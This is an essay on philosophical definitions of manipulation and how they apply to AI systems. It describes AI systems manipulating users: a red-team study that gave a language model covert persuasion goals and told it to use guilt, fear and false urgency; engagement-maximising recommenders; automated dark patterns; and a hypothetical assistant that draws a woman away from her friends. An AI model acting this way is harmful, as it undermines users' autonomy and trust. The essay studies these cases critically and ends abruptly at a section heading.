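# Philosophers' accounts of manipulation and their use for AI systems

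## What a definition of manipulation has to do

Manipulation is a kind of influence on what people believe, feel, want or do, and the word usually carries disapproval. Everyday examples include guilt trips, flattery before a request, peer pressure and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours). Philosophers began to analyse the concept only in the 1970s. Much of the early work concerned advertising and medicine. Many ethicists hold that if a doctor manipulates a patient into an operation, the patient has not validly consented to it. Interest revived in the 2000s because of the debate over "nudges", small changes to the wording or layout of a choice that steer people towards a supposedly better option. Companies, researchers and lawmakers have since borrowed philosophers' definitions to say when an AI system manipulates its users.

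Most discussions start by placing manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can weigh. Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) takes an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. She neither convinces nor forces him, since he still sees no good reason to take the drug and takes it only to stay on good terms with her.

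Much innocent behaviour also lies between argument and threat. Noggle's example is dressing up for a job interview. A good suit is hardly an argument, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of how somebody will work, and it isn't a threat, but few people would call the candidate a manipulator. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, adds the examples of a smile for a shop clerk and a pat on the shoulder for a colleague having a bad day. He points out that tone of voice also influences listeners without giving them reasons, so a definition that counted every such influence would classify all speech as manipulation.

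The contrast also fails at both ends. Cohen takes one case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin and Cohen both regard this as manipulation, though James used only good arguments. At the other end, Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a bored rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be far harder to resist, yet we call the threat coercion, not the offer. So manipulation can't simply be a moderate amount of pressure.

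These problems also arise when people outside philosophy use the contrast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Taken literally, this definition of manipulation includes wearing a suit to an interview, because interviewers are rarely fully aware of how the suit affects them.

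It helps to separate two questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb has manipulated him, but most people would say he was right to. Someone who counted every influence except persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and condemned all manipulation, would even have to condemn wearing a suit to make a good impression. The philosopher Allen Wood recommends keeping the moral verdict out of the definition, so that the facts a definition picks out can serve as grounds for a verdict. What follows concerns identification, and discusses ethics only where a definition depends on it.

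The encyclopedia sorts most answers to the identification question into three families. On one view, manipulation bypasses reason by influencing people without sufficiently engaging their capacity to deliberate. On another, it is trickery that leads the person being influenced (the target) into a false belief or some other faulty state of mind, such as groundless jealousy. On a third, it is pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a teenager nags for a new phone. Cass Sunstein's definition belongs to the first family, as does that of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. Noggle started from trickery and later extended his account to pressure. Michael Klenk instead considers whether the influencer (the person or thing exerting the influence) chose a method in order to show the target reasons.

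None of the families covers every case. The nagging teenager tricks nobody and hides nothing, while Iago, who ruins Othello with insinuations, uses little pressure. Kenton and colleagues (2021) joined the families with an "or" in their definition for AI systems that use language. They reasoned that a broad definition makes for a safer system, but conceded that theirs might be too broad. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that such a list inherits the false positives of each item on it. The list is also awkward for engineers. A team told to prevent "manipulation" would still have to ask which kind, because a disclaimer may deal with hidden influence but does nothing about nagging.

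### Doubts that any definition will work

Some philosophers conclude that the search for a definition is a mistake. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has what she called combinatorial vagueness. Manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative.

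Cohen's chapter *Manipulation* (2025) develops this idea in much more detail. It treats manipulation as a cluster concept, one that applies by family resemblance, and lists ten criteria. Two are the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. The others are getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how unexpected such influence is in the situation. The more of these an influence has, the closer it comes to a textbook case, but there is no formula for combining them. Cohen's *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) argues that people perceive manipulation when they see one person's influence on another as like operating a machine.

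In the opening chapter, Cohen tests a definition of Gorin's with two examples that show why he thinks formulas fail. David tells Dina, truthfully, that a party will be full of useful contacts, but he is really hoping that her friend, whom he wants to go out with, will come along. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked David whether she should go, but he does see it if David sought her out, knowing that she was interested in him. David gives the same good reason and has the same ulterior motive in both cases. A reader could not learn from Gorin's definition that it matters who started the conversation, and would have to know that already.

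This is a serious challenge, but it depends on judgments about cases, and Cohen accepts that readers won't share all of his. In one case, a shrewd beggar waits until a family has walked into an expensive chocolate shop before asking the father for money. The father gives, in keeping with his own values. Cohen calls this manipulation and uses it as a counterexample to Noggle's view that manipulation must involve a mistake. Readers who think the beggar only timed his request well won't accept the counterexample.

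If people recognise manipulation by perception, AI developers also face a practical problem. They can do little except ask people what they perceive, and Klenk warns that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation.

Anne Barnhill, another sceptic, argues that in applied ethics, naming the feature of an influence that bothers people often matters more than agreeing on a definition. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation. That seems the right attitude for AI, because a definition can be useful even if it doesn't capture the everyday meaning of the word, as long as people applying it reach the same verdicts and can explain them.

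### What AI adds to the problem

Many definitions depend on what the influencer intended. Noggle (1996) states in *Manipulative Actions* that an action is manipulative only if the influencer intends to lead the target astray. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a friendly conversation. The words alone don't settle which it is, but we can at least try to find out a human speaker's motives. It is unclear whether a language model that produces the same sentence has motives at all.

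One reply is to look for an intention outside the system, or for something that can stand in for one. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an article on chatbots and European law, suggests the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the system's foreseeable effects. A recommender system, for example, may have a built-in incentive to make its users more predictable, because that keeps them engaged. But these substitutes can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A designer may have wanted higher sales without considering how the system would achieve them, even though its effect on customers was obvious. Foreseeable harm is also closer to negligence than to intention, so a definition that accepts it covers something somewhat different from intentional influence. The article acknowledges that matters get more complicated when a system acts autonomously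 from its designers.

Another difficulty is that what a person wants may change over many conversations. A salesman usually has a few minutes with a customer, whereas a chatbot may talk to the same person every evening for a year. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides some evidence of such change. In its short experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked them straight afterwards, so the effect might have been fleeting. To test for a lasting effect, they set up a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which people used AI daily and were randomly assigned to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

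Changing wants are a problem for definitions because saying that an influence led someone astray requires a standard of comparison for the outcome. Suppose a man goes into a shop for a plain grey raincoat, and the assistant flatters him into buying a yellow one at twice the price. To say that he was led astray, a definition has to specify what his purchase should be compared with.

One answer is what he wanted when he walked in. This answer assumes fixed preferences, meaning that what the target wants does not depend on the influence we are judging. The assumption causes few problems for a ten-minute sale. But if the assistant has given him a lifelong taste for bright clothes, the grey coat is the one he would regret years later, and it is no longer obvious why we should judge the influence by what he wanted before it.

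Another answer is what he would have bought if he had thought about it properly, which might mean checking the price elsewhere and discounting the flattery. That relies on a rational ideal, a norm for how a person ought to believe, feel, desire or deliberate. In Noggle's examples, beliefs ought to be true, and people ought to attend to the relevant ones. Desires ought to match what people believe they have most reason to do, and emotions ought to fit the situation. A rational ideal avoids the trouble with changing tastes, but someone has to specify the ideal. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's own standard, and the influencer's view of what would be ideal for the target. He admits that reasonable people disagree about whether a given event calls for anger or only annoyance, and he doubts that an objective standard exists.

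Both answers depend on an assumption about the target that the influence alone does not establish. It is still unclear whether any account can identify manipulation without one of these assumptions.

### Three test cases

In the first case, from Klenk, a digital health assistant looks through a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The message is in plain view, its purpose is easy to guess, and it may even do some good. But it is doubtful that the user should feel ashamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making people feel guilty may not be manipulative when they are about to do something seriously immoral, but ordering a meal is seldom seriously immoral. Klenk complicates the case by adding that some users might willingly sign up for such an assistant.

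The second is an interface that nobody designed as a whole. In A/B testing, software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and measures which version does better. Klenk, drawing on the designer Harry Brignull, describes tools that run the test and then install the winner automatically. If the measure is how long people stay on the site, the winning page may well contain what designers call dark patterns, such as an exit so tedious to find that visitors give up looking. The site's owner wanted good numbers and may never have seen the page. If the visitors were manipulated, it is hard to say who manipulated them.

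The third case is hypothetical. A woman who sees friends most evenings starts using an AI assistant to plan her week, and gradually begins talking to it about other things. It tells her, truthfully, that it is available at any hour, that it remembers what she said last month, and that two of her friends have cancelled on her three times since spring. It says openly that it would like her to spend more time with it, and that the company behind it earns more when she does. After a year she prefers spending time with it to seeing her friends. She knows how this change happened and is glad of it, but she would have been appalled if someone had described this life to her at the start.

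## Accounts that look at the target: bypassed reason and hidden influence

Sunstein, like Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, identifies manipulation by what happens to the target. He holds that the target has thought too little, while Susser and his co-authors hold that the target doesn't know what is influencing the decision. AI researchers often cite the two views together, though the views conflict even over ordinary cases such as guilt trips.

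### Sunstein and the word "sufficiently"

Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He set out this definition in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) and used it again in his 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*. His clearest example is subliminal advertising, which works on viewers who never notice it. On this view, manipulation comes in degrees and is always intentional, so snow doesn't manipulate people even though it changes what they do without making them reflect.

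Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of actual couples, and even a passenger who shouts that the car is about to crash, since the driver brakes before thinking about it. How much deliberation is enough therefore has to vary with the situation. Sunstein says the standard is objective and depends on whether the influencer engaged the target's judgment, whatever the target believes about it. He gives no threshold, but he does offer a symptom of manipulation, which is that people who discover it often feel betrayed, and justifiably so. But we can't tell whether that feeling is justified without already knowing how much deliberation is enough.

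One of Sunstein's examples shows how subtle judgments about manipulation can be. Officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit. The warning is true, but the risk would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, which would worry hardly anyone. He considers the warning mildly manipulative, and perhaps justified if it saves enough lives.

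Graphic health warnings are a better test because they led to a court case. The US Food and Drug Administration wanted to require frightening pictures on cigarette packets, and a federal court objected that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion rather than to inform. An appeals court later struck down the rule for lack of evidence. Sunstein thinks that whether the pictures are manipulative depends partly on what smokers understand after seeing them. If they grasp the risk better than before, there is a good argument that nobody manipulated them. If they don't, the pictures may be manipulative, though he would still defend them for the lives they save. An experiment could help settle the matter, which is a strength of his account.

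Trusted testimony is harder for Sunstein's account. Suppose a patient takes a pill without asking questions because her doctor of twenty years recommends it. Sunstein can say that trusting a good doctor is a sufficient way to decide, but the patient would think just as little if a salesman in a white coat had won her trust. The two cases differ in whether the trust is deserved, and measuring how much she deliberated doesn't capture that difference.

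Peer pressure causes the opposite problem. Sunstein says that calling a truthful message about what most people do manipulative would strain the concept, because such information can be part of deliberation. That seems right for such a message in a letter from the tax office. But suppose friends tease a woman until she agrees to a drink. She may deliberate carefully, weigh the embarrassment against the hangover, and then drink. To call this manipulation, Sunstein would have to say that embarrassment is the wrong thing for her to weigh, which is a judgment about her reasons rather than about how much she thought.

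Sunstein's objections to manipulation are separate from his definition. One is that manipulation offends autonomy and dignity by making people instruments of someone else's will. The other concerns welfare and comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that individuals usually know their own interests better than outsiders do. A manipulator bypasses the person with the best information, and is probably also serving himself, because somebody who cared about the chooser could usually just explain. Sunstein accepts that this objection has limits, since a person who cared only about welfare ought to celebrate a manipulator who was benevolent, knew everything and never made mistakes. He also thinks manipulation can be justified by consent, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique she can think of to keep him sober.

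### What changed in 2025

Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of whether it is wrong, and offers more than one account. In an interview about the book with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, he describes manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective and deliberative choice.

The new wording requires a trick. This makes graphic warnings easier to classify, because it is hard to see how an accurate picture in plain view could be a trick. Friends who tease someone would also not count as manipulating them, though they may be doing something else wrong. But Sunstein's own examples fit the new wording awkwardly. He jokes in the interview that if people dislike his book he will be so sad that he doesn't know how he will cope, and says that this was an act of manipulation. He also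 counts a subscription that takes one click to start and repeated meetings to end. A customer can see that cancelling is a nuisance and keep paying because of it. If that is trickery, the word covers a good deal of plain obstruction. "Respect" also needs a standard as much as "sufficiently" did, since someone has to decide how much obstruction is disrespectful.

Sunstein now puts AI near the centre of the subject. The first chapter of the book lists cases for readers to judge, starting with a platform whose AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on, in order to maximise engagement, until some users seem addicted. In the interview, he warns that algorithms can exploit information about each person's weaknesses to sell things. He leaves open whether the remedy should be law, or disclosure and social norms.

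### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), explains that hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition. Manipulators impose a hidden influence by exploiting a vulnerability, and precise targeting makes the manipulation more effective.

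Susser and his co-authors illustrate the idea with two groups of friends. You love martinis but ought not to drink. The first group wants company and parades martinis in front of you until you give in. The second knows that you worry about your weight and quietly posts articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay sober. Susser and his co-authors say that only the second group manipulated you, even though it led you to the decision you thought was right. You could see what the first group was doing and take it into account. They conclude that the issue is awareness, not rationality.

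Susser and colleagues therefore judge the trusted doctor differently. A patient can follow her doctor's advice with little thought and not be manipulated, provided the doctor isn't secretly earning a commission on the pills. Graphic warnings are also acceptable, since smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. The warnings wouldn't be acceptable if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require them, hoping that smokers would take up drinking. But Susser and colleagues are stricter than Sunstein about peer influence. Minnesota once told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, in order to get the other 10% to pay. They call this plausibly manipulative because, although the statement was true, its purpose may have been hidden.

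They also accuse Sunstein of inconsistency. Tricking a kidnapper is manipulation, but it is justified, so the trick seems to have engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as it should have. Sunstein had anticipated this objection in a footnote, which explains that "sufficiently" refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified. That removes the inconsistency, but we still don't know how much reflection is enough.

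Their clearest example is Facebook. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to a leaked strategy document, the company could detect when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure" and let advertisers reach them at those moments. Facebook denied that it offered tools for such targeting. Susser and his co-authors say that if it did, the practice was undoubtedly manipulative, because few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment.

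Their more instructive examples come from Uber, the ride-hailing company. Its maps for drivers mixed current demand with predicted demand, which misled drivers about where they would earn more. On this account, that was manipulative. The app also lined up the next passenger before the current ride had ended, and told drivers who tried to log off that they were $10 away from earning $330. Drivers may have felt pressured, but they could see what was going on, so these tactics don't count as manipulation. The messages would count if Uber secretly timed them for days when a driver had bills to pay.

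### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that many manipulators hide nothing. He borrows a case from Barnhill in which a father repeatedly tells his adult daughter over a weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In a case from Gorin, an employee who wants a promotion openly drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and praises drunkenness until she relapses. Klenk adds the case of a marketing expert who starts seeing ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the ads, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

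Susser and his co-authors reply that in such cases, if the target can't resist the influence, it is coercion, and if she can, she has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply is weak. The father has taken away none of his daughter's options, so he isn't coercing her even if she can't bear the guilt. And most manipulators' targets act on bad reasons, so saying that she did too doesn't rule out manipulation.

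Klenk also has an objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. On that view, a car salesman who flatters a buyer isn't manipulating her if she sees through it, even though he behaves just as he would with a more gullible customer. Klenk finds this implausible because whether someone is manipulating ought to depend on what that person does. He also thinks the view shifts the burden to the victim. If targets can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they may seem to be at fault when they don't, and governments may prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators.

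The best reply is to separate attempted manipulation from successful manipulation. Susser and colleagues compare manipulation with deception, which also succeeds only if the target falls for it. We don't blame the victims of fraud, or excuse a swindler because his customer sees through him. Susser and colleagues also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could forbid those without asking how alert each target was. I think this answers the complaint about burdens, but it doesn't help with the father, who isn't trying to hide anything. Defenders of the account can only say that he is applying pressure, which needs another name and another remedy. That is reasonable, but it makes hidden influence one kind of manipulation among others.

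### From definitions to an experiment

Susser later joined a group, mostly from Google, that adapted these ideas to language models. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change users' behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. The output must also be likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decision-making. The paper quotes the 2019 definition and mentions Klenk's objection to it in a note, but its own definition requires neither hiddenness nor intention. Dropping intention is useful for AI because an evaluator can assess an output's likely effects without having to determine what the model meant by it.

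*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It describes manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, which is close to Sunstein's account. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

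Participants gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a topic such as a policy or how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to the model for at least five turns, while a control group read cards with arguments. The researchers gave the model the covert goal of arguing for one side. In one version they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other they instead told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

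The researchers measured the model's behaviour by having another language model look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for public policy. Cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had asked for them, and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

The effects on people followed a different pattern. In finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did and made participants more likely to stake their bonus on their chosen strategy. In public policy, both versions beat the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between them, even though one used many more manipulative cues. In health, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in belief, but this may be because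 a model uses guilt mainly with people who are already resisting.

None of this measures bypassed reasoning. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed her mind in response to a good argument. Counting cues doesn't show that reasoning was bypassed either, since someone can notice an appeal to fear, discount it and be convinced by the next sentence. Telling participants about the covert goal and then asking for their opinion again would help. If a participant then gave up her new belief, that would be better evidence of manipulation than the original change of opinion alone.

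The hidden-influence account fits the experiment no better. The study classes an open appeal to guilt as a manipulative cue, but Susser and his co-authors would not. They would, however, object to the covert goal even in conversations with no cues. The control group's cards were also one-sided, and participants weren't told this beforehand. If manipulation is hidden influence, the study may therefore have no unmanipulated group for comparison.

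### The EU's prohibition

European law mixes the two ideas. A 2023 draft of the ban in the EU's AI Act, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, covered "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", a clear case of hidden influence. It also covered "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which presupposes a definition of manipulation. Under the draft, the technique had to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which is closer to Sunstein's account, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Susser and his co-authors don't require a changed decision, since they think people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the Act as passed applies only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

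*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that this will miss chatbots that do damage through months of seemingly insignificant conversations. It also questions whether labels help, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know to be artificial, and a label may even increase their trust. Susser and his co-authors could answer that such a label discloses the wrong fact, because knowing that you are talking to a machine doesn't tell you what it is trying to get you to do.

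### The three test cases

The health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of a meal gives him little to reflect on, so Sunstein's 2015 definition probably counts the message as manipulative. The user's consent may justify it if he signed up for such messages. Susser and his co-authors would consider the message as open as Uber's reminders, unless the assistant secretly times it for moments when the user feels low.

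Both accounts require intention, so they are hard to apply to the web page that software assembled from test results, which the owner may never have seen. The idea of a manipulative practice helps a little, since a reasonable owner should expect trouble from software that rewards whatever keeps people on the site. But visitors who give up looking for the exit usually know that leaving is difficult. They are being obstructed, which Sunstein now counts as manipulation but Susser and his co-authors do not.

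The woman who comes to prefer her AI assistant to her friends has had a year to reflect, and the assistant told her its aims and who profits. By both accounts, then, the assistant did not manipulate her, with one possible exception. Sunstein might worry about its remark that two friends keep cancelling, because he allows that a true statement can manipulate by fixing attention on one aspect of a situation. Anyone who still thinks something went wrong needs another explanation.

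Each definition needs a norm, but not fixed preferences, to reach these verdicts. Sunstein's needs a norm of adequate deliberation, and the cases of the doctor and the teasing friends suggest that this norm has to cover the quality of people's reasons as well as how much they think. Susser and his co-authors require less, mainly that people can find out what is influencing them. But they also speak of vulnerabilities, and a driver's wish to reach a round number is a vulnerability only if it ought not to keep him driving. Their idea of autonomy may add another standard, since it involves decisions that people can endorse as their own.

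Preferences matter more in Sunstein's welfare objection, which relies on people knowing their own interests. A year ago the woman would have said this life was bad for her, and now she says it is good. Mill advises us to trust her judgment, but that doesn't settle which of the two judgments to trust.

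## Accounts that look at the influencer: induced mistakes and indifference to reasons

The father who talks about being sick with fear until his daughter cancels her trip to New York hides nothing, and she may think carefully before giving in. Noggle and Klenk would look at him instead of her. Noggle would ask whether he was trying to get her to make some kind of mistake, and Klenk would ask why he chose guilt as his method.

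### Moving people away from an ideal

Noggle pictures a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. On this account, each lever has ideal settings, and a person acts manipulatively by trying to move a lever further from them, even if the attempt fails.

People ideally attend to what is relevant as well as what is true, so someone can manipulate them without saying anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work while she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack brings up the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit.

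The same techniques can be used innocently. Someone who describes a famine in vivid detail, so that listeners give it the weight she thinks it deserves, isn't manipulating them. Neither is a therapist who uses conditioning to help a patient want what he already believes he should want. But in a well-known story, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They were manipulating him, because they gave him a desire that matched nothing he believed he had reason to do. If Noggle is right, counting appeals to guilt and fear, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Gemini, can't by itself show that a model manipulates.

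### Whose ideals count

Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by what the influencer thinks would be ideal for the target. He argues partly from a parallel with lying, since people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks that a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell whether they are breaking it, and influencers can be sure only of their own view of the ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Claudia Mills takes a similar view, in which a manipulator offers reasons he knows to be bad, disguised as good ones.

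In Barnhill's story, which Klenk quotes, the father sincerely thinks that his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty, so by Noggle's 1996 definition he isn't manipulating her. Noggle accepts odd results of this kind. He says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't acting manipulatively, just as a person who honestly preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The racist commits a different wrong, which may be worse than manipulation.

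Jason Hanna holds instead that the relevant faults are objective. On his view, the father does manipulate his daughter if her guilt is out of proportion to a holiday in New York. Applying this view therefore requires deciding how much guilt such a holiday warrants. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) credits Noggle's definition with avoiding disputes about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality, but Hanna can't avoid them so easily.

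For AI, though, Hanna's standard is more practical. Noggle admits that even when the influencer is human, an outsider judging whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that we should mostly encourage people to examine their own intentions. A company can't rely on a chatbot to do that, but the company can check whether users came away with false beliefs or exaggerated fears, if people agree on which fears are exaggerated.

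### Pressure and better judgement

Noggle's 1996 account has trouble explaining how pressure can be manipulative. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Noggle revised the account in 2020 and developed the new version in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulative pressure works when, and because, the target acts against their better judgement (akrasia). Acting this way is a mistake, as is adopting a faulty mental state, so trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 1996 paper already classified temptation as manipulation. The revision adds that the mistake can lie in the choice itself.

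Cohen doubts that manipulation always involves a mistake. A case in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* illustrates this better than Cohen's own example of the beggar outside the chocolate shop. Taylor hates drinking, but he needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He drinks to keep his place, and he may have judged, correctly, that this is better for him than paying higher rent elsewhere.

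Noggle could say that Taylor's better judgement is the one he would have reached without the pressure. But the pressure is now part of Taylor's situation, and he would be foolish to ignore it. Or Noggle could say that Taylor is giving in to a mild threat, which isn't manipulation at all. Then a parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone after deciding that a quiet house is worth the price hasn't been manipulated either, while one who buys the same phone and regards it as a lapse has. That distinction is defensible, but it means that whether the teenager has manipulated the parent depends on how the parent sees the purchase. Noggle has since restated the theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), and Cohen has written a commentary on it.

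### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks that most manipulators don't care whether their targets make mistakes. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit where children will take it wants them to eat well. A politician who cares nothing for the environment may give voters excellent arguments for protecting it because those arguments win votes. Klenk counts both as manipulators, though neither is trying to cause a mistake. Klenk (2024) adds in *Rethinking Manipulation* that even a swindler usually wants the money and would be content to get it without deceiving anybody.

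On Klenk's own definition, someone manipulates a target when they aim to have some effect on the target, and the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain their choice of method. In 2021 he called this careless influence. He later dropped the word "careless" because it suggested that manipulators are lazy. Many of them plan with great care, but they are indifferent to whether their method reveals any reasons to the target.

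For Klenk, it doesn't matter whether the influencer wishes the target well. Klenk accepts that loving parents manipulate small children all the time, and says that an advertiser who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits, without caring about the people who read it, need not be manipulating them. It's hard to see how the advertiser differs from the politician, since both give good reasons for the sake of something else. Klenk would presumably answer that the politician would switch to bad arguments if they worked better and the advertiser wouldn't, but nobody could learn that from reading the poster.

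Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk treats manipulation as the wider category, since a manipulator may be indifferent to reasons of any kind. Noggle modelled manipulation on lying, so his account differs from Klenk's much as lying differs from bullshitting. Klenk also thinks the comparison fits language models, which produce plausible text whether or not it is true. The fit is closer for models trained only to predict text than for models also trained to get answers right.

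### Testing for indifference

Since nobody can observe indifference directly, Klenk suggests asking what would have happened in other circumstances. His example in *(Online) Manipulation* is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users messages called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have sent these messages even if they had shown users no reason to be mindful? If so, perhaps because the designers only wanted people to open the app, the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's manuscript has "no" where his definition requires "yes", which looks like a slip.)

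For AI output, Klenk proposes a different comparison, between what the system produced and what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. A discrepancy suggests indifference. Engineers could try this, for instance by running one model with each aim. But the politician with the excellent arguments would pass, because somebody who sincerely wanted to inform voters might have given the same speech. A discrepancy can also have other causes, such as a model that explains things badly.

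*Interpersonal Manipulation* contains a stricter condition, under which an influencer also manipulates if the method doesn't actually reveal reasons. Taken literally, this would make every sincere but incompetent teacher a manipulator. Klenk's later statements improve the account by leaving this condition out.

### Machines without clear intentions

When a criminal uses a language model to write scam messages, we can ask what the criminal intended, but that doesn't help when a system arrives at a manipulative method by itself. Klenk therefore interprets aims as functions. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers, even if no individual intended that, and a video site's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching.

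Jessica Pepp and colleagues reached a similar position in their 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines*. They require that a behaviour occur at least partly because it tends to have the influence in question. In their example, a streak of mud may affect what people do, but it isn't there because of that effect. This allows that machines can manipulate but excludes accidental influence. Investigators can also look for evidence that the condition is met, since they can often establish what a training process rewarded even when they can't identify the model's goals.

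*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, sorts possible definitions by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" let evaluators judge intent by behaviour. The definition leaves out harm, which seems right, since people can be manipulated for their own good. But it requires covertness, so it has trouble accounting for guilt trips and other open manipulation.

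Kenton and colleagues avoid intention in another way. Under their either-or definition, a system manipulates people if bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure makes them respond in a way that benefits it. Klenk objects that such a list gives regulators no common reason to object to everything on it. He also doubts that a text classifier, like those that detect hate speech, could apply the list, because the words alone don't determine whether a text is manipulative. This is less of a problem for developers than for a classifier that sees only the text, because developers can also examine how they trained the model.

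Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the person affected. He distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, which he defines as behaviour explained by an injustice. On this account, technology can manipulate people whatever its internal workings, so it need not have intentions. However, evaluators would first have to agree on a theory of injustice.

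### A model that learned to manipulate

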